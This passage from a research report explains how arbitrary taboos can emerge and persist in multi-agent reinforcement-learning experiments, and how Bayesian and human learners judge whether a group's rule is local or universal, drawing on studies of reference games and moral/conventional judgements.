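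The 2021 version stresses that these agents have no "mental" models of rules, violations or punishment. They chase a marked agent because doing so has been rewarded in the past. So a group can enforce a taboo, and benefit from it, without any member representing what the others think. The set-up makes this easier than it might be elsewhere, because every agent can see from the mark who has broken a rule.

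### Why a pointless rule helped

Surprisingly, groups did even better, for a while, when they also punished eating a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the total rewards of the silly rule groups and the important rule groups. The silly rule groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The test statistics imply large gaps between populations, of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations. The first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

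Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing and complying. To punish, an agent has to spot a marked agent, get close and aim, whichever berry the offender ate. To comply, it has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately, so only practice at enforcing carries over from one taboo to another. A second taboo gives agents more of this practice because it produces more offenders early on. Agents in the silly rule groups at first ate more forbidden berries and received more punishment than those in the important rule groups. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though their world contained twice as many.

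The researchers also tested agents one at a time. They copied each agent's network at 20 points during training and put it in a room with only one object for up to 30 steps, with learning switched off. Agents from the silly rule groups avoided the poisonous berry more, and were quicker to zap a marked agent, than agents from the important rule groups.

Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong in the important rule condition (r = −0.79), but in the silly rule condition it was weaker and could be chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). The silly rule groups all punished a lot, which leaves less variation to correlate. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, since they differed only in the number of taboos, but it still does not isolate practice as the cause. Marking some agents at random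 could isolate it, because the others would get more practice at punishing without an added rule.

It is less clear how far this explains the many silly rules in human societies. The advantage lasted only through the middle of training, and the 2021 version suggests that the burden of maintaining a useless rule may have cancelled it out later. Human groups always have new learners, so they might stay in the stage where extra practice helps. But children grow up among adults who already know how to enforce rules, whereas these agents all started from nothing together.

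People may also transfer enforcement from one rule to another less easily than these agents did, because human offenders do not all turn the same colour. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines the related question of whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo and gave agents what they call a "hefty" reward for punishing offenders. They compare this setup to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker could publicly label acts as unlawful but ordinary citizens did all the enforcing. Their experiment shows how agents learn to enforce and obey an existing rule, but not where the rule's content comes from or why anyone would want to punish.

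Some newer work with language models also fixes the rules in advance. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents compete for rewards and can report each other. A report may lead to an agent's removal, and a removed agent earns no further rewards. The researchers supply the function that determines whether an agent has broken a norm.

### Punishments that create their own rule

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the content of the norms emerges from the agents' behaviour. In the paper's Classifier Norm Model, each agent learns to predict what the group will punish and receives an extra reward for punishing in line with that prediction.

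The agents learn from a public record. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the record shows what that agent saw and whether it zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars could share. Not zapping counts as approval, even if the agent was just busy eating.

Each agent trains a classifier Ψ on this record. Let c be what the potential punisher saw, and let z be 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not. Ψ(c) is the predicted probability that it fired. Over M such occasions, the classifier tries to minimise the loss

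L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

This loss, called cross-entropy, is highest for confident mistakes. If an agent did fire, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The prediction then feeds into a "pseudoreward" Ω, which the agent receives on top of its ordinary rewards:

| What the agent does | Prediction | Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Zaps another agent | Ψ(c) ≥ 0.5 | +α |
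| Zaps another agent | Ψ(c) < 0.5 | −β |
| Does not zap | Any | 0 |

In the main experiments β was twice α, so the penalty for a zap that went against the prediction was twice the reward for a zap that matched it. An agent loses nothing by letting an offender go. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that agents want to punish along with the group, based on research about people, but they leave the target of the punishment open.

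These agents were tested in a version of the planting game from the previous section, in which berries of a given colour ripen faster the more of that colour there are. This version has 16 agents and three colours. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefers blue. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so grey agents are usually those that leave the planting to others. In a second game, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

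At first, agents zap each other more or less at random, or to get at a berry. The classifier turns weak patterns in this behaviour into strong ones, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. This happens partly because the training gives cases with a zap and cases without one equal total weight, even though zaps are rare. The ideal prediction for a type of agent therefore passes 0.5 as soon as others zap that type more often than average, however rarely they zap anyone.

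Suppose that half the agents within range are grey and half are red, and that by chance the others zap grey agents 3% of the time and red agents 1% of the time. The ideal predictions are then about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for red. Agents now get a bonus for zapping grey agents and a penalty for zapping red ones, which widens the gap. As the wider gap enters the record, the classifiers become more confident. This feedback turns a chance difference of two percentage points into a rule against leaving the planting to others.

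With the classifier, groups in the planting game came closer to a single colour and earned more. On average over 20 runs, one colour made up more than half of the berries. Groups in the pollution game also did better. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the planting game and rose in the pollution game, so the gains must have come from a change in whom the agents zapped rather than from less punishment.

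A group can end up with a bad rule. In some runs, the agents settled on planting blue berries, although red or green would have left half of them better off and the other half no worse off. If they happened to plant a lot of blue early on and to zap those who weren't planting, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and punishment then helped keep the group planting it. An observer therefore can't assume that a group's rule reflects what its members want or what is good for them.

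Vinitsky and colleagues then changed parts of the design to see which ones mattered, running the pollution game ten times for each change. Normally the classifier stops learning after 50 million time steps. When it kept learning, the group's rewards rose sharply at first and then declined. The researchers are not sure why, but one of their explanations is that once a taboo succeeds, nobody does the forbidden thing, so nobody punishes it, and a classifier that is still learning may forget that it is forbidden. The behaviour can then return. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but a frozen classifier cannot learn the rules of a second group, a problem discussed in a later section.

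In another test, agents learned only from the zaps they saw themselves. They did better than agents without a classifier but not as well as agents with the public record, probably because they had fewer examples. Making the pseudoreward smaller than the value of an apple also reduced the benefit slightly.

The public record matters because a punishment can teach people who were not its target. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as socially caused information that makes an act less likely in a given context than it would otherwise have been. By this definition, a sanction also works on everyone who sees or hears about it, which ordinary reward learning does not capture well. In the experiment by Köster and colleagues, a zap changes the points of only the agent that fires and its target, but in the Classifier Norm Model every agent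 can learn from every zap.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses correlated equilibria to explain how norms emerge. In a correlated equilibrium, players base their choices on a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light.

### Familiar habits and mistaken causes

In the Classifier Norm Model, agents want to punish what others punish. A simpler motive may be enough to start a taboo. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* points out that people tend to like what is familiar and that unexpected events are usually unpleasant. Someone who sees an unusual act may therefore feel a little worse and be less friendly to the person who did it. If so, people could begin to enforce a habit before anyone thought of it as a rule. Suppose nobody in town A has ever happened to eat the pink berry, and the first person to try one gets cold looks, which are already a sanction. The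 evidence for this motive is indirect. For example, people put in a happy mood by an unrelated video donate more and punish less than people put in an angry mood.

This would explain why people punish unusual acts in general, but not why taboos so often come with a warning. Many taboos may begin as mistakes about causes. Suppose a child in town A falls ill, and the parents and neighbours go over what the child did differently that week, remember the pink berries and tell everyone to avoid them. If they are wrong about the berries, children will keep falling ill. Nobody eats the berries any more, so people look for another cause and add a second taboo. The list can grow this way without anyone setting out to make rules. Nobody learns that the berries are harmless, because someone would have to eat them to find out.

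People are more likely to reason like this if they expect every serious event to have an explanation. In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa explained why a granary had collapsed on the people sitting under it. They knew termites had eaten through the supports, but they also wanted to know why the granary fell just when those people were there, and for that they blamed witchcraft.

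The reason for a taboo can then get lost as one generation learns from another. Children in town A can learn from the scoldings to leave the berry alone without hearing about the sick child. After some generations, most people may say only that this is how things are done here. The taboo began as a claim about health, which could be true or false, but now looks like an arbitrary custom.

Sometimes the original guess is right. Joseph and Natalie Henrich argued in 2010 that food taboos in Fiji protect pregnant women from toxins in certain sea creatures. The same process can produce both useful and useless taboos, and the people who inherit them often cannot tell which are which. This account does not explain rules that rulers or priests imposed for their own reasons. It is also still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it. If many taboos started this way, most of them should be about common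 misfortunes, and groups that suffer fewer misfortunes should have fewer taboos.

Once a group punishes an act, the taboo can spread widely even if it is useful nowhere. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, draws on theories of cultural evolution in which punishing spreads within a group because members conform, and between groups because people copy those who are doing well. A neighbouring town might copy A's berry taboo because A is rich, even if the taboo did nothing to make A rich.

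### What silly rules reveal about enforcement

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* offers another reason groups with useless rules might do well. The agents in this model already know every rule and how to punish. They are unsure only whether enough other members will enforce the rules, and the useless rules help them find out.

In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Punishers give up a small amount each time to show that they are willing to punish. Members can leave the group for a safe payoff of 0, and they have no reason to come back, because they learn nothing new outside.

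If a share θ of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth 2θ − 1 on average, before subtracting that small cost. This is 0.2 with 60% punishers, so membership is worth having, and −0.2 with 40%, so members should leave.

In the simulations, each group started with 100 members. When members were already confident that about 60% of the group were punishers, and were right, silly rules only did harm, and groups with many of them were more likely to shrink or collapse. This was no longer true when members started out much less confident but the true share stayed the same. Their initial belief then carried the weight of only two observations, 1.2 for punishers and 0.8 against. Seeing one bystander fail to punish lowers a member's estimate from 0.6 to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and leaving starts to look sensible. In a group with no silly rules, the member can learn more only by risking another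 loss. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, the member sees about nine more bystanders before the next important interaction, while risking almost nothing. By then the estimate will probably be back near 0.6.

After 250 time steps, about three-quarters of the groups with this many silly rules still existed, with 50 members on average. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even those that survived had lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, the groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Gillian Hadfield says silly rules help people answer the question "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?"

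This argument assumes that the same people punish violations of silly and important rules, which may not be true outside the model. If a town is strict about berries but ignores fraud, the fines for eating berries will give newcomers too much confidence in their neighbours. The argument also requires silly rules to place little burden on people, but taboos on nutritious food, for instance, can be a heavy burden.

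### What punishment hides from the learner

For the offender, a harmful act and a harmless but forbidden one have the same immediate result. In the silly rule condition, a zapped agent loses 35 points whether it ate the poisonous berry or the harmless one. Köster and colleagues call the two rules "isomorphic" for an agent that has not learned how the poison works. The agents came to avoid both berries, so their behaviour is no evidence that they had learned this.

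Good enforcement also makes the difference between the berries harder to discover. To tell them apart, an agent would have to eat both, ideally unseen, and then track how much its other berries were worth 100 steps later. An agent that avoids both never gets this evidence. Agents in the no rules condition could eat any berry without punishment, but they still could not work out the difference from the information available to them.

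The agents in the Classifier Norm Model have a similar limitation. Their classifiers predict which acts the group will punish, but not whether the rule does any good, so a group can end up enforcing blue. *NormGym* (2026), a test for newcomers to a group, also uses deliberately arbitrary norms that only sanctions enforce.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* argues that important rules tend to vary between places only for a reason, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. A system that doesn't distinguish the two will overestimate how likely a new place is to share a familiar dress code and underestimate how likely it is to have a speed limit. If the system can't follow every rule at once, it will also relax them all equally, when it should keep the important ones and give up some of the silly ones.

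Suppose town A punishes people for eating either the harmless berry or a slow-acting poisonous mushroom, and an agent trained there moves to town B, which punishes neither. At first the agent will probably avoid both and miss out on the berries. If it then experiments, it will find that eating the berries is rewarding. It will find the same about the mushrooms, because the punishment was the only bad consequence it could connect with them, so it may well start eating them again.

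## What evidence can show that a rule is local

An agent from town A can learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded in town B, but not how widely town A's rule applies. The rule's scope is a fact about several groups that the agent can't observe directly. The agent can estimate it by comparing how well each possible scope predicts what it has seen.

### Why one group is not enough

Suppose every town forbids exactly one of four berries: pink, red, blue or yellow. Under hypothesis U, all towns share one rule, and each of the four was equally likely to be that rule. Under hypothesis V, each town draws its own rule from the same four, independently of the others. U therefore means that every town practises the same rule, whatever its people think of outsiders. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of U against V:

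odds after = odds before × P(data | U) / P(data | V)

A child in A sees scoldings and fines, and these data D depend only on A's own rule, r. If there are m options, A's rule is any one of them with probability 1/m under both hypotheses. So

P(D | U) = Σ (1/m) P(D | r) = P(D | V)

where the sum runs over all m rules. The ratio is 1. After ten thousand scoldings the child can be certain that A forbids the pink berry, but the odds of U against V are exactly where they started.

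The odds change once the child visits other towns. If k towns all forbid the pink berry, the probability of this is 1/m under U and (1/m)^k under V, so their agreement multiplies the odds for U by m^(k−1). With four options, this factor is 4 for two towns, 16 for three and 64 for four. A child who initially thought U one-tenth as likely as V would think it 1.6 times as likely after finding that three towns agree.

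If B turns out to forbid the yellow berry instead, U is false. But travellers make mistakes, so a disagreement is rarely conclusive. Suppose a traveller misreads a town's rule 5% of the time, with each wrong answer equally likely. Readings of two towns then differ about 10% of the time under U and 75% of the time under V, so a disagreement divides the odds for U by nearly 8. If the traveller misreads only 1% of the time, a disagreement divides the odds by about 38. One careful observation of a difference can therefore outweigh several agreements. Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols have tested whether people treat consensus as evidence of a rule's reach, which the next section discusses.

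U and V leave out other possibilities, such as a rule that all the towns on a coast share but nobody inland follows. In that case, a traveller who kept to the coast would wrongly favour U.

### When agreement means less

The factor of m per town assumes that all options are equally likely. If a town would pick a rule with probability p under V, each further town with that rule multiplies the odds for U by 1/p. If nine towns in ten would independently ban a poisonous mushroom, finding the ban in a second town multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. If only one town in fifty would ban the harmless pink berry, finding that ban in a second town multiplies the odds by 50. Agreement on a silly rule is therefore much stronger evidence for U than agreement on a useful one.

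Two towns may agree because of contact between them. Suppose that under V there is a probability c that B copied A's rule. The towns then agree with probability c + (1 − c)/m. With four options and c = 0.5, that probability is 0.625, so agreement multiplies the odds for U by 1.6, rather than by 4 as it would without copying. If B certainly copied A, or if settlers from A founded B and kept their old ways, agreement is no evidence for U. In Hu and Leung's simulations, communities with enough links between them all settled on the same convention, although the game favoured none. A traveller who counted those communities as independent cases would become almost certain that something other than contact had made them agree.

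Contact between the towns weakens the evidence from a disagreement less than the evidence from an agreement. If the traveller has read both towns correctly, a disagreement still rules out U. But the dates matter, because someone who learned A's rule ten years ago and B's rule today may have found a change over time that both towns went through, rather than a difference between them.

### Visitors and people who travel

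The main evidence about who a town's rule applies to is how people treat those who cross a border. The table lists four possible scopes for A's ban and whether the people of A would disapprove in each case.

| Whom the ban covers | Resident of A eats in A | Visitor from B eats in A | Resident of A eats in B | Resident of B eats in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of A, at home | yes | no | no | no |
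| Anyone who is in A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Residents of A, wherever they are | yes | no | yes | no |
| Everyone, everywhere | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Ordinary life in A provides cases only for the first column. A fine for a visitor rules out the first and third rows. A scolding for a resident who ate the berries on a trip to B rules out the first two. Leniency is weaker evidence than punishment, because the people of A may excuse a visitor who they think could not have known the rule. Cases for the last column are rare, because the people of A seldom see what the people of B do at home.

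### When silence counts as evidence

The result about one group assumes that the learner has seen only that group. It changes if the learner could have seen violations in either group but saw them in only one. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people notice this. They told 480 adults about an island where, in most versions, two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, live side by side. About a third of each group wore something such as a ribbon. A video then singled out four wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." The participants judged whether others on the island were also breaking the rule.

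If the video draws its examples at random from everyone who is breaking the rule, a narrow rule makes each example more probable, because it has fewer possible offenders. For n examples,

P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))^n

where size(h) is the share of the island that the rule covers under hypothesis h. Psychologists call this the size principle. If the four offenders all belong to a people that makes up 20% of the island, each one favours the narrow rule by a factor of 5, and all four together by 625. If that people makes up 80%, the combined factor is only 2.4.

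The adults' judgements moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the model's. The last column below is calculated from the other figures by treating the share of adults as a probability.

| Offenders' people as share of island | Model's probability that the rule covers the other people | Adults who applied it to them | Prior odds for an island-wide rule that would match the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
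| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |

Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior bias towards inclusive rules. Anyone who follows the size principle needs some such bias, since otherwise they would infer the narrow rule whenever all the examples came from one group. But no single prior fits all three rows. A likely reason is that many participants did not treat the four examples as a random draw from the whole island. If the video had been only about the Glerks, the earlier result would apply, and the examples would not be evidence about the Hibbles.

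Participants also judged a visitor to the island, a purple, spiky creature called a Zorg. When the offenders came from the 20% minority, 42% of judgements applied the rule to the visitor but only 28% applied it to the other islanders. This makes sense if participants treated a lack of objections as evidence that the rule didn't apply. They had seen many of the other islanders wear ribbons without anyone objecting, but had no such evidence about Zorgs. Similarly, a child in A learns nothing about B from not hearing scoldings there, because the child wouldn't have heard them anyway.

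### Learning how much people differ

U and V are extremes, and a more flexible learner can estimate how much groups or people vary. Hierarchical Bayesian inference does this by placing beliefs about particular cases under a general belief about the population they come from. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain how people settle on names for things. The paper's model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), covers language conventions rather than rules enforced by punishment, but speakers face a similar problem of scope because a word that works with one listener may not work with the next.

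The evidence comes from reference games, in which a speaker describes one of several abstract shapes so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and shorten it to "martini" after a few rounds with the same listener.

An agent in CHAI has a belief about φ_k, the meanings that partner k gives to words, and a belief about Θ, how such meanings are distributed across the whole community. After observing partner k's behaviour, D_k, it updates both together:

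P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) P(φ_k | Θ) P(Θ)

The first term is the probability that a partner with meanings φ_k would have behaved as this one did. The middle term is the probability that a member of a community described by Θ would give words those meanings. The last term is what the agent already believed about the community. The middle term links the two levels, so the agent's view of the community shapes what it expects from a stranger, and what it learns from each partner changes that view. Θ includes both what is typical and how much people vary, so the agent can learn that everybody understands "dog" but few people understand a piece of medical jargon.

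Hawkins and colleagues compare this with two simpler kinds of learner. One pools what it learns from all partners, as if they were the same person. The Q-learners in the coordination games did this, keeping a single set of estimates for everyone they met. The other kind starts afresh with each partner.

A simplified example shows the difference. A speaker initially gives a stranger an even chance of understanding "martini", then uses the word successfully four times with each partner. The table shows the chance the speaker gives each new partner before they talk, calculated with the standard rule (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

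| Learner | First partner | Second partner | Third partner | Next stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools everything | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pools nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pools partly, like CHAI | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The learner that pools everything counts each round as a separate trial, while the one that pools partly counts each partner once, since four successes with one person show only that this person understands. More rounds with the same partner would not make the partly pooling learner more confident about strangers, much as more scoldings in A are no evidence about B. Infants may make a similar distinction. Spelke and Powell found that 8- and 9-month-olds expected a new group member to perform an action only if they had seen more than one member do it.

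People in reference games behave like the third learner. In 1992, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener after six rounds, and speakers went back to long descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues extended the test to 92 people in networks of four, who typed descriptions to each of the other three members in turn. Each pair played 16 rounds, and a coloured avatar showed who the partner was. Descriptions became shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when the partner changed. But the first description given to each new partner was shorter than the first given to the previous partner.

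The words people used are evidence that the last effect was not simply due to practice at describing shapes. Members of a network increasingly used the same words as members they were not currently talking to, while different networks settled on different labels. People also agreed as much with their second partner as with their first. In simulations of learners that pooled what they learned from all their partners, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after they switched partners, because they held on to what their first partner had taught them.

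Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people may generalise differently if they think their partners have already met one another. If three friends all say "martini", a fourth friend of theirs probably will too. But the three may have picked up the word from each other, so their agreement is weak evidence about what people outside the circle say.

### Groups between the person and the population

The basic version of CHAI has partners and a population, but no groups. If half of an agent's partners say "martini" and half say "lamp", it learns that usage varies, but not that red players say one and blue players the other. Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, added the missing layer. Each person i belongs to a group z, whose members' usage centres on θ_z:

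P(Θ, θ_z, φ_i | D_i) ∝ P(D_i | φ_i) P(φ_i | θ_z) P(θ_z | Θ) P(Θ)

In the simulations, the strength of the link between a word and a shape follows a normal distribution at every layer, with a variance of 1 around the value in the layer above. From these settings, one can calculate how far an agent should generalize from one partner to others. Suppose an agent knows for certain that a partner in its own group links "martini" to a shape with strength x, where 0 would mean no link. It should expect a strength of two-thirds of x from another member of its group and one-third of x from an outsider. After three such partners, it should expect 0.86x and 0.43x. With unlimited partners from its own group, it should expect the full x from the next member but only half of x from an outsider.

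The agent must meet a second group before it can expect more than half of x from a new one. If it knows two groups well and both centre on x, it should expect two-thirds of x from a third. This is a graded version of the result about U and V, with U corresponding to zero variance between groups and V to a large variance. These simulations fixed the variance in advance. An agent that had to estimate it would need data from at least two groups, because it cannot measure differences between groups from one group alone.

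The accompanying experiment shows what people assume when they lack such data. In it, 132 people talked only within networks of four, each labelled red or blue. They described shapes using an average of 9.4 words for their first partner, 8.3 for their second and 7.3 for their third. They then described the same shapes for a new member of their own colour, using 8.0 words on average, and for a member of the other colour, using 8.9. Nobody had seen how the other colour described the shapes, so the gap between 8.0 and 8.9 must reflect a prior assumption that groups differ.

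The effect is small, perhaps because the colours were arbitrary. When 500 other people tried to identify the shapes, the descriptions written for the other group were at best slightly easier to understand. The model was also given each person's group. The researchers leave open whether the model extends to moral norms, which even young children may expect to apply across groups. People may simply assume that moral norms vary less between groups, or these norms may need a different kind of model.

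### Inferring rules from what others pass up

For rules of conduct, a learner also has to separate what people may do from what they want to do. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people treat desires as personal and norms as shared by everyone in a social context. If a diner leaves a tray on the table, there may be no rule about returning trays, but a rule seems more likely if someone then asks the diner to take it back. In an experiment with 200 American adults, belief in a norm about trays or litter fell after a violation and rose after someone enforced the norm, as the researchers' Bayesian models predicted.

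Tan later gave this kind of inference to artificial agents. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) starts from an ordinary Markov game and adds a list of candidate norms. Each norm is a function that labels an agent's history 0 if it complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. For each candidate norm, every agent starts with a subjective probability that *all* agents comply with it nearly all the time. Agents also subtract from their rewards an expected penalty for breaking norms they believe in. Oldenburg and Tan call this a norm-augmented Markov game.

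In their game, agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a river gets dirty. Some land belongs to particular agents. Each agent has one of three roles, which the others can recognise from its appearance. The list has 68 candidate rules. One forbids taking apples from other agents' land, and another requires agents that look like cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty.

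After seeing the others take actions a in state s, following history h, an agent updates its belief in a set of norms N:

P(N | h, s, a) ∝ π(a | h, s, N) P(N | h)

Here π is the probability that agents who know and follow N would act this way. To calculate π, the learner uses planning to work out the value Q of each action the others could take if N held, then assumes that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Considering every possible set of 68 rules would take far too long, so the learner updates its belief in each rule separately.

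A learner can infer a rule without seeing any punishment, by watching others pass up something they would presumably like. For example, an agent next to an apple on someone else's land can take it for a reward of 1 or leave it for 0. Without a rule against taking the apple, the agent in the model takes it with probability 0.73 and leaves it with probability 0.27. With the rule, breaking it subtracts 1 from the reward, so both probabilities are 0.5. Each time the learner sees an agent leave an apple, the odds that the rule exists are multiplied by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86. The learner starts with a belief of 0.05 in each rule and treats a rule as real at 0.95, so it needs to see ten apples left in a row.

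A newcomer among three experienced agents learned most of their five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan say that model-free learners, such as the berry-planting agents of Köster and colleagues, need millions. The comparison favors the newcomer, which starts with a reasonably accurate model of the world, a full view of everyone's actions and a short list of possible rules that includes the right ones. It also does much more computation at each step.

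The newcomer believed in too many rules as well. By the end of an episode it had accepted 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and some arose by accident. For example, nobody had broken a rule against moving when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the river never got that dirty.

Oldenburg and Tan also ran groups of three learners with no experienced agents to copy. Each learner starts with little belief in any rule and picks some at random to try out for 15 steps at a time. Their beliefs soon differ, since each sees different evidence. But each assumes that the group shares some rules, so when one happens to follow a rule, the others take this as evidence for it and become more likely to try it themselves. This eventually leads them to agree on a set of rules, again without sanctions.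 Many of these rules are silly, such as one against moving while facing east.

### Why modelling others is not enough

Unlike the agents that learned from zaps, Oldenburg and Tan's agents have to represent what others want and plan. But they still cannot recognise that two groups have different norms, because each agent assumes that there is one set of norms and that all the others already know it. This deliberate simplification saves the learner from having to work out what each agent believes about the rules. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may be inaccurate, since other agents can be uncertain too.

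Suppose such a learner watches people from A and B near some pink berries. The people of A never take the berries. The people of B take one 73% of the time, as the model expects of people without a rule. With the numbers from the apple example, if more than about 15% of the observations are of people from A, the learner will eventually become certain, as it sees more data, that the ban covers everyone and that the people of B keep breaking it. If the share is lower, it will become certain that there is no ban and that the people of A happen not to pick the berries. Both conclusions are false, because the ban covers only the people of A.

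A designer could partly fix this by adding group markers to the rules. The list already has rules for agents that look like cleaners, so it could also include one for people who wear A's colours. The learner could then discover A's ban, but it would still treat the ban as a rule that everybody shares. Discovering the ban would not lead the learner to expect that a third town might have its own rules.

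What is missing is the middle layer that *Respect the code* added to CHAI. Each group would have its own set of norms, and a prior Θ would describe how much groups tend to vary. For two towns, the combined model would be

P(N_A, N_B, Θ | data) ∝ P(Θ) P(N_A | Θ) P(N_B | Θ) × Π π(a_j | N_g(j))

where the final product runs over the observed actions, and g(j) is the group whose norms apply to agent j at the time. What g(j) depends on is itself uncertain. If rules follow people, it depends on where the agent comes from. If rules belong to places, it depends on where the agent is. Observations of visitors can help to settle this.

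The learner may also have to work out who belongs to which group. Without a visible marker, a resident of A who eats berries could be breaking the rule or belong to a group that permits it, and a learner that is free to invent groups can explain every violation this way. If the neighbours scold the eater, the eater is probably a rule-breaker, and if they see it and do nothing, the ban may not cover that person. To learn from such sanctions, the model would have to include punishing as an action that norms make more likely. Oldenburg and Tan's framework allows sanctions, but their experiments left them out.

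Even then, a narrow rule is harder to learn than a broad one because fewer people provide examples of it. In another of their experiments, agents died and newcomers replaced them. Prohibitions that applied to all six agents survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties that applied to a role held by only two agents faded even with lifespans of 600 steps. The duties faded partly because agents often dropped them halfway through when they switched to trying out other rules.

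### Recent work on norms that vary by group

Detecting sub-communities with their own norms is still a research problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists several partial methods. An agent can cluster others by behaviour, compare the norms it has recorded for different communities, or track which agents move around together. It is hard to apply these methods to large populations and to decide how finely to divide them. The paper also discusses how to tell an individual's norms from a society's, and describes part of that problem as open.

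Work on language models has mostly taken a different approach. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms vary too much between communities, and change too fast, for a model to rely on what it learned in training, so it should instead watch which acts its current community sanctions. A model that does this can learn any norm, however strange. But if it followed this approach strictly, it would not pool evidence across communities, and would have to learn afresh in each one that people object to theft.

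Two benchmarks test how well language models pick up the norms of a small group. In *LoSoNA* (2026), a model reads a group chat whose members follow a hidden norm, then answers the last message. For example, a group of friends may respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. *SCENE* (2026) lets the model take part in the chat, so it can also learn from how the others react to its mistakes. A learner with no other experience could not tell from one group's chat that the norm is local. But a language model has read about many groups and presumably expects sympathy after bad news, so the friends' different response gives it evidence that their norm is local.

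In *NormGym*, models' stated beliefs about a norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The beliefs also stopped improving early, even though the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. One act of compliance is weaker evidence than a sanction, since people may leave a berry alone for many reasons. But it is still evidence, and Oldenburg and Tan's newcomers learned most of their rules almost entirely from seeing others comply. A model that learns almost nothing from compliance has to break a rule in each new group, or watch someone else break it, before it finds out that the rules there are different.

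## How children and adults judge how far a rule reaches

Most children grow up in a single group, and scolding within that group cannot show them whether other groups share its rules. Yet by about age three and a half, children judge that some rules apply more widely than others. They must be using something besides the enforcement they see, such as what a rule is about or what they already assume about rules.

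### Turiel's questions

The standard test of how far someone thinks a rule reaches comes from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began this work in the 1970s. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure. An interviewer tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, for example by pushing another child off a swing or talking in class without permission. The interviewer then asks whether the act is wrong and how bad it is, whether it would be all right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it, whether the rule applies to everyone everywhere, and why the act is wrong.

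The question about the teacher roughly tests whether the child treats the rule as practice-independent, and the question about other places tests whether she applies it universally. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version in which the interviewer combines the two questions by asking whether the act would still be wrong in a culture where everyone thinks it is fine.

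In the classic studies, children say that hurting someone is serious and that it is wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says, because the victim suffers. They say that breaking a dress code is less serious, that the teacher could allow it, and that other places may have different rules. Researchers have found this pattern in people from toddlers to adults, in many countries and religions, and in children with autism, though not in psychopaths. Psychologists call the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional. Conventional rules in this sense are often enforced, as dress codes are, so they usually count as norms in this report's terms.

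Turiel and his followers concluded that the answers go together in two sets, one moral and one conventional. They held that people in every culture give the moral set for acts involving harm, injustice or rights, and the conventional set for all other violations.

If they are right, a child in town A can sensibly guess a rule's scope without visiting other towns. She sees a child cry when someone pulls his hair, before any adult steps in, and has good reason to think that a child in town B would cry too. Nobody cries when someone eats a pink berry, so the scolding is her only evidence that eating one is wrong. The method fails if the harm is hard to see, as with a slow poison, or if people believe in a harm that doesn't exist.

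### Taboos that pass for moral rules

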